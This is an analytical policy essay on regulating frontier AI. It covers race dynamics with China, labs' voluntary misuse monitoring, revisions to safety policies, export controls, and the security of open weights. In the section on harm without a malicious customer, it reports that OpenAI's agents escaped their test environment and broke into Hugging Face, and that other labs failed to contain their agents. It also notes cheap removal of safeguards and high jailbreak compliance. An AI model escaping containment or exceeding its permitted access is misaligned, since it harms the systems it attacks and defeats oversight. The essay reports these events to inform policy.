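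In the essay that reports Sheehan's comparison, a scholar of international relations and technology replies that Chinese companies exploit American progress, so racing ahead doesn't guarantee a larger lead, and slowing down would also slow China. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that China's pace is independent of America's, but it doesn't show that America would keep its whole lead. That would require *s* to be 1, and if a slowdown takes time to reach the followers, *s* would start well below 1.

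With *s* at 0.5, both sides are partly right. The American lead shrinks by 1.5 points, as Trump fears, and Chinese models are 1.5 points weaker than they would have been, as his critics hope. Which effect matters more depends on the threat. Relative strength may decide a contest between two armies. But when a criminal attacks a hospital with a downloaded Chinese model, only that model's ability matters, not the size of the American lead.

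The size of the slowdown matters at least as much as *s*. A rule that slowed the leading labs by 1 per cent for a year would set them back 0.15 points, or less than four days of progress. Even if Chinese labs didn't slow down at all, the American lead would hardly change, so Trump's argument is weak against a rule this light.

China could also slow its own developers. If it cut their pace by the same fifth, the gap would stay at 5 points no matter how much they depend on American models. According to the essay, Beijing introduced its first major AI regulations in 2021, and Chinese officials have repeatedly called for more oversight, including at the UN Security Council in September. Such calls are easy to make, and none of them commits China to slowing down.

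Beijing seems willing to act against its leading AI companies when it sees a threat to its own interests. It has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over customer data they allegedly sent to Claude, according to a report by The Information cited in NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*. But those investigations concern leaked data, so they are little evidence that China would hold back a model because it was too capable.

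## Would labs control misuse as well without rules?

Opponents of frontier AI rules count on labs to monitor their customers whether or not a law requires it, and so far some labs have. None of the three American state laws obliges a developer to watch its users, yet Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts, publish reports on the misuse they find, and run classifiers that turn some paying customers away. They have their own reasons to do this, since misuse damages a company's reputation and the same systems help it catch rivals who copy its models. It is less clear whether other developers do as much, or whether any developer would continue if the cost rose steeply.

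### What the companies promise

Twenty companies have agreed to publish a policy on severe AI risks, most of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards on released models, but they differ on when the company would stop and how often it tests.

| Company | Safeguards on released models | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Timetable for testing |
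|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No |

A "yes" means only that the policy addresses the subject in some way. xAI's policy outlines procedures the company "may utilize", which commits it to little. Cohere's focuses on harms such as malware and child sexual exploitation rather than catastrophes. The safeguards can take several forms, including limits on who gets access, so a company can get a "yes" in the first column without reviewing any customer accounts.

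No Chinese developer is among the twelve, although DeepSeek sells access to its models through its own API. DeepSeek may monitor its customers, but outsiders have little evidence of whether it does. The scientists behind the chikungunya grant application found that a competitor's model accepted requests that Claude refused, so standards vary among commercial providers.

Outside checks are limited even at the companies that publish the most. Anthropic now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, but its policy requires an external review only when the model is very advanced and the company has heavily redacted the report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. According to Anthropic (2026), in April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit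 Trust, which helps govern it, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked. None of these arrangements requires anyone to measure how much misuse the monitors miss.

### Caution as a handicap

Supporters of regulation reply that the absence of rules is what penalises caution, because only careful labs then slow themselves down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

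A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. Suppose two labs each earn $100 million a year. A new safeguard costs $5 million to run, and if only one lab adopts it, customers worth $15 million move to the other. Each lab that adopts it also makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $4 million to both. One lab's earnings, in millions of dollars, are then:

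| | The other lab adopts it | The other lab does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adopts the safeguard | 103 | 84 |
| Does not adopt it | 119 | 100 |

Either lab earns $16 million more by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does. So both skip it and earn $100 million each, when each could have earned $103 million if both had used it. A law that made them expect a penalty above $16 million for skipping the safeguard would lead both to use it and leave both better off. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not be enough by itself.

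The law also has to cover the labs' main competitors. If each lab lost customers worth $15 million to a foreign developer outside the law, the two labs would earn $88 million each, less than if neither had adopted the safeguard. A common duty removes the competitive disadvantage only among the companies it covers, and the state laws' thresholds leave out many developers that compete on price.

Misuse monitoring fits this picture only in part. In its post announcing a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it put its existing safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", including the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since added similar classifiers. This is good evidence for premise 2, at least for the largest Western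 labs and their current level of protection. A safeguard can be worth its cost to a lab if it drives away few customers and protects the lab's reputation.

Data retention looks more like the dilemma. Soon after OpenAI began testing a way to avoid storing customers' data, Anthropic relaxed its 30-day storage rule for eligible customers. Competition probably sped up that change, though it may also have pushed both companies towards a better design.

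### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known case of a lab loosening a safety promise because of its rivals is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

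Many people had understood the promise as unconditional, but it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how the clause changed. In 2023 it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter in the piece's LessWrong discussion found it odd to read an earlier promise to delay "if needed" as meaning only if other labs delayed too.

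Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

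Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, whereas the new one starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if others do. An update in April made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit.

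Supporters of common rules can cite all this as an admission that competition weakens voluntary caution. A sceptic can reply that a company that only wanted to sell more would give the same explanation. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are strong, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Williams and Freund think the collective-action problem is real, but they argue that if Anthropic believes this, it should campaign harder for strong regulation.

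The policy change alone doesn't show which motive weighed more. Anthropic later paused some of its riskier training, in August 2026, though no rule required it to, which is some evidence against the cynical reading. But the pause was partial and brief, so it doesn't show that the company would accept a long delay its competitors didn't share.

Anthropic's controls on misuse changed less than the headlines suggested. It kept its existing classifiers and access controls as commitments that do not depend on anyone else. The protections it moved to the industry-wide list were mostly ones it does not yet have, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of such security "currently not possible". The episode therefore gives little reason to expect labs to stop monitoring their customers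 soon, and much more reason to doubt that any lab will take on a heavier burden alone.

### What the labs ask for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and two other Anthropic founders. By the time Willison wrote about the letter, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

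The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Asking for such tools falls well short of asking for a legal limit now.

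Anthropic has been more specific about binding rules. In January 2026, Amodei argued for starting with transparency laws that apply to every frontier company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's new scaling policy goes further, recommending that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators and for permission for labs to coordinate.

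One would expect these requests from companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but also from companies that want to look responsible without giving up much. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and labs that request an international effort can keep racing while they wait for governments that may never act.

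By early September, the lawmakers behind the binding state laws on frontier AI were asking the labs to move first, while lab employees were asking the government to act. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers urged all frontier labs to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing development, and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

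OpenAI's decisions that month to pause training and cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of concern than any letter, because OpenAI gave something up by making them. But it was alarmed by its own models' behaviour, and neither decision shows that it would give up as much to stop customers from misusing a model that otherwise worked well.

### Can rules make labs less careful?

Some opponents go further and argue that rules would weaken the safeguards labs already have. One worry is that staff would have to keep complying with a law after it goes out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow and writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A test a legislature chose at the start of that period would be useless by the end.

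Anthropic saw this happen with a rule it wrote for itself. Its first scaling policy required it to test its models at least every three months. The company found that this made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it believes the extra time made them better. Anthropic could correct its mistake after about a year, while a legislature might take much longer or never do so.

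This is a good argument against writing detailed test schedules into law. It is weaker against the three state laws, which let each large developer write and revise its own framework. Those laws are too new to have produced much evidence.

A light rule could also make stronger regulation less likely. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* raises the possibility of "regulation fatigue", in which lawmakers who have passed a weak law see no need for a stronger one. The post also considers the opposite, that weak laws make strong ones easier to pass, and finds the evidence unclear.

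### When a weak duty lowers safety

The most precise version of the claim that rules can backfire comes from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a mathematical model that the journal PNAS published in 2026. It has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for some use, such as medical screening. The order of moves matters:

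1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist can raise that level further, and the firms sell the product.

Safer products earn more in this model, but each further step in safety costs more than the last. Let *x* be the level of safety that the developer reaches and *y* the final level. In the simplest case, with an equal split of the revenue,

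Developer's payoff = ½*y* − *x*²

Specialist's payoff = ½*y* − (*y* − *x*)²

| Rule | Developer's level (*x*) | Final level (*y*) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each firm does half the work and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer, which moves first, knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall or leave the market. The developer therefore does no safety work and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit and stops at the legal minimum, which leaves the product slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

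The drop can be larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer then earns more by doing its share. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety as long as both firms stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum lowers safety for every split in which both firms get part of the revenue.

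The last row of the table shows how a rule can help both firms. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking the promise. Minimums for both firms make the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues prove that if each minimum is slightly above what the firm would have chosen, both firms gain and the specialist's final safety level rises twice as much as the developer's. They suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. If so, a lab that asks for rules can be acting in its own interest and still want the rules to work.

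The rule that backfires in the model applies only to the specialist. SB 53 and similar frontier laws apply to the developer, so people who cite the model against them misread it. In a worked example with one developer and three specialists, a minimum for the developer alone slightly improved all three products. The warning about backfiring applies better to the main alternative, regulating only the uses of AI. It might also apply if a law made banks and hospitals responsible for monitoring their own staff's use of AI, because the provider could then be tempted to monitor less closely.

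The backfiring result also depends on how one models the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes several competing specialists and bases the benefit of safety spending on research into how models improve with more training data. Under these assumptions, weak rules do not backfire, and legal minimums for either side raise safety spending. Tsoy also finds that without a rule, the developer may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its work. But strict minimums cut profits, which could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

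Neither model fits malicious users well. Both assume that a safer product is worth more to the firms that sell it. That is reasonable when the danger is a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but a fraudster wants a model with fewer safeguards and may pay extra for one. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The models help work out which company a law should bind, but they do little to predict how hard a lab will look for criminals among its customers.

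### Harm without a malicious customer

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of harm that misuse monitoring cannot prevent. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities, so even perfect monitoring of every account on OpenAI's API would not have stopped the attack.

By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain their AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). Two of the four are the labs with the best-documented misuse monitoring, and another is a government body that tests AI for safety. A lab that is good at catching malicious customers can evidently still fail to contain its own agents.

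Different safeguards apply to internal tests, such as isolating test systems from the internet, logging what agents do and stopping them quickly. Anthropic aims to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for problems. But Anthropic assesses its own progress toward that goal, and outsiders see even less of a lab's internal tests than of its public service.

The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in because the companies disclosed it. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Recent assessments suggest that the American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Requiring labs to contain agents and report their escapes would do nothing about a fraudster with a downloaded model, but it would address a danger that comes from the labs.

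## Which measures reach the actors that frontier rules miss?

Frontier laws place no duties on a fraudster with a downloaded model, on most developers below the compute thresholds, or on a foreign government ministry that trains its own system. Governments and companies can still slow these actors by restricting access to chips, rented servers and unpublished weights, and by fixing the software flaws they exploit. The burden on responsible labs ranges from almost nothing to the temporary loss of a product.

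### Export controls on chips

Chip controls mainly slow foreign states and companies that want to train large models. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls delay China's frontier AI, raise its costs and give the United States time to deploy its own. The controls cost American AI labs little, because chipmakers lose the sales. They affect criminals only later, if Chinese developers publish weaker models as a result.

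Developers can work around a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which built highly competitive open models under export controls, but it also says the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power. Buyers can also smuggle chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before the US Justice Department broke it up.

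$160 million buys about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for GLM-4.7, they could train that model in 24 days. A large frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take them more than seven years. A control that lets some chips through can therefore hold back a rival's largest projects while doing little to prevent the training of models that are good enough for many crimes.

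American export policy has loosened too. Since January 2026, the government has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Foreign companies can also rent restricted chips through the cloud. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bipartisan bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would restrict this.

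### Export controls on models

Controls on models work best while a company still holds the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this exemption gives foreign developers who train on American-controlled hardware an incentive to publish their weights, since doing so frees the weights from the controls. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing those model controls.

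The order that took Fable 5 offline that month went further by treating access to a hosted model as an export, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, so the order was at least aimed at states. But it burdened a responsible lab more than any other measure discussed here. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 could soon download a capable model that nobody monitors. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers it unsettled whether the government can use export law this way.

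Once weights are public, export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints" (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Following an open model from training to use shows where those chokepoints could be.

To build the next version, a developer needs chips and often the answers of a leading closed model. A government can restrict both. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, defines "adversarial distillation" as copying at scale through unauthorised access for a foreign adversary's benefit, so a rule using that definition would leave ordinary distillation legal. After release, anyone running a model with trillions of parameters still needs data-centre chips or a company that hosts the model, and governments can restrict those too.

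Export controls can't stop someone from using a copy they have already downloaded, or a smaller model that runs on gaming cards. They also do little about an American who misuses a model in America, because nothing crosses a border. Requiring a licence for foreign downloads would make developers check the identity of everyone who wants the weights. An article in Just Security objects that this would destroy open access without effectively reducing foreign risks.

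### Customer checks and monitoring by hosts

Many people use open models without downloading them. According to the National Law Review article, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The companies that run these models for others could monitor and block misuse much as a lab does.

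A law could therefore require hosts to identify heavy users, run classifiers on requests and close accounts that show serious misuse. Companies that only rent out chips don't see the requests, so the law could only require them to check who the customer is and what the computing seems to be for. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made American cloud companies report some foreign customers' AI training, but the rules never took effect.

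These duties would mostly slow lone criminals and small groups, who can afford a few dollars for a hosted run but not their own rack of chips. They would add little work for labs that already monitor their own services, and would stop less careful hosts from undercutting those labs. Banning a user also cuts off more help when every host has to watch for the same misuse, because a user banned by the only host that checks can move to another the same day.

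Determined users, especially large groups, could move to a host abroad or buy hardware, and then nobody would see their requests. The monitoring duty would also expose ordinary customers to false alarms and loss of privacy, including hospitals that chose an open model to keep their data private. A fair version would exempt models that customers run on their own machines, but criminals could use that exemption too. Still, having to spend $15,000 on graphics cards before starting a fraud is a modest obstacle.

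A September 2026 article in Lawfare described a harsher measure that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would also push legitimate customers away from those models, whereas monitoring duties target misuse of any model, wherever it was developed.

### Testing and filtering before release

A developer can still change its model before it publishes the weights. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed them from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Testing a model as released is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with it.

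In a worst-case test, like those OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, the developer removes the model's refusals, trains it further on a dangerous subject, gives it useful tools and measures how much help it provides. If the retrained model exceeds a set limit, the developer changes the model or keeps the weights private. The retraining is cheap, but hiring biologists to judge the results may be expensive.

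Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Filtering works mainly against people who lack the expertise to retrain the model, and it is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking.

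A release condition would not burden closed labs, but it would delay responsible developers of open models by some weeks and might make their models less useful to scientists. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. In the United States, a licensing scheme could face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but would include free-speech protections in any such scheme either way.

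A test done before release also becomes outdated. The developer can try only the retraining methods and tools that exist at the time, but attackers can apply later methods to the same weights, which cannot be recalled once released. The tester should therefore leave a wide margin below the limit, and regulators should still expect some mistakes.

American and European lawmakers can't easily force a developer in Beijing to test its models. They could bar companies in their own countries from hosting models that haven't passed a worst-case test, which would give foreign developers a commercial reason to submit their models for testing. People could still download untested models.

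### Protecting weights from theft

Securing unpublished weights mostly slows states, which are the most likely to steal them. Labs can limit which staff have access to the weights, watch for large transfers, and use trusted execution environments, which Gomes lists among the possible protections. These sealed areas of a chip keep the machine's operator from reading a model while it runs, but they don't prevent distillation.

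Protecting models from theft costs labs money and slows research, because engineers have to work through extra controls. Even the best protection now available might not stop a state, but it can make theft slower and easier to notice. This protection is more valuable the further a lab's unreleased models are ahead of those a state can download for free.

### Sharing warnings between labs

Some groups use several labs' models at once, so a ban by one lab leaves them with the others' models. Suppose a group uses three labs' models, and each lab has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting it. If the labs don't share detections, the chance that the group loses all three accounts is under 3 per cent. If they share every detection and all act on it, the chance is 66 per cent.

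When labs share bans, they also spread mistakes. Suppose three labs each wrongly ban one customer in a thousand, independently of one another. An innocent person who uses all three has a one in a billion chance of losing every account if the labs act separately, but about a 0.3 per cent chance if each lab adopts the others' bans. Labs should therefore share the evidence for each ban, so that the others can check it, and give customers a way to appeal.

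Competitors who jointly decide whom to refuse may also risk breaking antitrust law. American labs are asking Congress for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for cooperating against security threats and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A narrow version could let them share information about stolen credentials, linked accounts and methods of attack, but not discuss prices or release dates. This would require little from labs beyond staff time. It would most hinder organised groups and distillers that depend on monitored services, but would not affect someone using a private open model.

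### A head start for defenders

Labs can also make attacks less useful by helping defenders repair their software first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws before models with similar abilities reached less careful actors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. OpenAI runs similar programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

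Repairing a flaw protects against anyone who would have used it, whichever model they have. It also helps against a lab's own agents if they escape. The lab loses some sales while it restricts the model, though Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict theirs without a law requiring it.

Defenders seem to have enough time to patch a single flaw before open models catch up at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. A Red Hat manager quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. The two delays add up to about eight weeks, while open models lag by four to seven months.

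Thousands of flaws arrive at once, which makes it hard to fix them all quickly. Companies that can repair their own code have coped fairly well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, and business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, have been much slower.

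| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The June figures come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). Over roughly 20 weeks, maintainers patched about 27 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 175. At the maintainers' pace, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws would take more than three years, even if no new reports came in.

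The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic can miss a patch when the project doesn't announce it, and by October it had sent nearly 5,000 reports that no human had verified. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers judged only one of 97 findings invalid and that an OpenSSL engineer praised the quality of the reports.

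Critics of Project Glasswing question more than its repair rate. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about a fifth of the company's findings. VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger doesn't match the publicity. But the project aims to get flaws repaired before attackers use them, so a low number of exploited flaws could also be a sign of success.

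VulnCheck's count of 1,654 duplicate findings is worrying because it shows that several people can find the same flaws, and an attacker with a similar model might find them too. Only about four months after Glasswing began, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos on one test of building attacks. By November, Glasswing had been running for nearly seven months, so defenders' head start may already be over for much open-source software.

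Publishing a patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, which leaves less time to install it before an attack. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Open models can now do some of this work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) cites the software developer Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks even small public clues can now reveal a flaw and that projects must release fixes faster. Once a patch is public, a company that takes 40 days to install it gains nothing from open models being several months behind frontier models.

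Having more people to fix software flaws would help more than finding more flaws. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute patches, and the US government is setting up a clearinghouse for them called Gold Eagle. In October Anthropic also began letting maintainers request scans, but they have to check the results themselves.

Another weakness of trusted access is that somebody has to decide which defenders to trust. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on frontier models had blocked its requests for help. In July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, so a hospital in Kenya had to defend itself without it, while attackers could download a slightly older model.

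### The case against restricting open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on open models can reduce visibility more than they reduce risk. If people can't get these models legally and have no good alternative, they turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and foreign providers, where nobody can audit their use. Poorer countries lose most, because downloaded models are one of their few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign company. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the specialised chips that AI needs. Gomes would put the safeguards in hardware instead. Chips would verify which workloads they run, and an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system.

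Some of the evidence for displacement, the claim that restrictions push users elsewhere, comes from companies whose employees use forbidden chatbots and from smugglers who sell chips. This shows that people evade rules, but employees who do so aren't necessarily trying to hurt anyone. Outsiders already can't see requests to a private copy of an open model, and publishing a stronger model wouldn't change that. Displacement is a serious objection to restricting a model when people can get an equally good one elsewhere. It is much weaker when a developer is about to publish a model with a dangerous ability that no other open model has, because a restriction would leave malicious users with something worse. Hardware controls may help eventually, but they don't cover chips people already own.

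The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that labs seeking antitrust protection should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have judged the risks. American companies would then have less reason to build on Chinese models, which carry their own dangers. In a government test using common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

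A safer American model would protect the businesses that switched to it, but a criminal could keep using the Chinese one. The institute also wants each release to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and admits that this leaves a narrow range. A model could meet both requirements by being better at law, accounting or ordinary science while knowing little about dangerous viruses. It would be much harder to make a model that beats the Chinese ones at programming but gives hackers no new help. For biology, the trade-off is acceptable only if the evaluators test a maliciously retrained version and can refuse the release, even when that breaks the schedule.

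Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the public resists preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly after the first sign of one. He concludes that campaigners should use their political influence to push for early action only where acting after that sign would be too late. He thinks this is true of AI takeover but not of criminal hacking, since governments would act long before hackers ruined the internet.

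He applies the same reasoning to biology. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then ban the dangerous models. He acknowledges that the best counterargument is that attacks are so rare and progress so fast that nobody may attempt one between those two stages. But he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and he thinks hacking alone would attract enough attention.

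The size of this gamble depends on how often people attempt attacks. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the period between mildly and extremely dangerous models lasts *T* years, the chance of getting no warning is

*e*^(−*λT*)

With one attempt every two years and a period of one year, that chance is 61 per cent. If AI triples the rate, as Alexander suggests in his reply that it might, the chance falls to 22 per cent. These rates are invented, but the formula shows that a higher rate reduces the risk without removing it. If investigators recognised AI's part in only half of these attempts, which is plausible when the attacker used a private model, the chance would rise to 47 per cent.

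A ban after the warning also leaves people with the copies they have already downloaded. That may be tolerable for hacking, where defenders can repair software and recover from many attacks. But a vaccine against a new virus might come too late for the first victims. The case for acting before any harm occurs is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking, even though the evidence that open models would let a novice make a pathogen remains uncertain.

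A government can take that precaution without banning open models by requiring filtering and worst-case tests for biological abilities, and withholding only the weights of models that fail. Alexander himself accepts that a good policy may happen to burden open weights. Bengio and colleagues also recommend screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which works whichever model the customer used. A state with its own laboratories could avoid this screening, but a lone attacker usually has to buy materials.

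The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would slow each kind of actor.

| Measure | Lone criminal | Organised group | State | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Little; only through weaker future models | Little | Much for the largest training runs | Much abroad, none at home |
| Controls on closed models | Little; open models remain available | Little | Some; harder to use or distil the best models | Some; less to copy |
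| Duties on hosts | Much, unless a small model is enough | Some; can buy hardware or go abroad | Little | Little |
| Tests and filtering before release | Much for biology, less for hacking | Some; may be able to retrain the model | Little | Much where the law applies |
| Security against weight theft | Little; rarely able to steal weights | Some | Some; theft takes longer | Some; must guard its own models |
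| Threat sharing between labs | Some | Much if it relies on monitored services | Some | Some; harder to distil rivals' models |
| Trusted access and faster repairs | Much against patched systems | Some | Some; can look for other flaws | Little; limits the damage if its agents escape |
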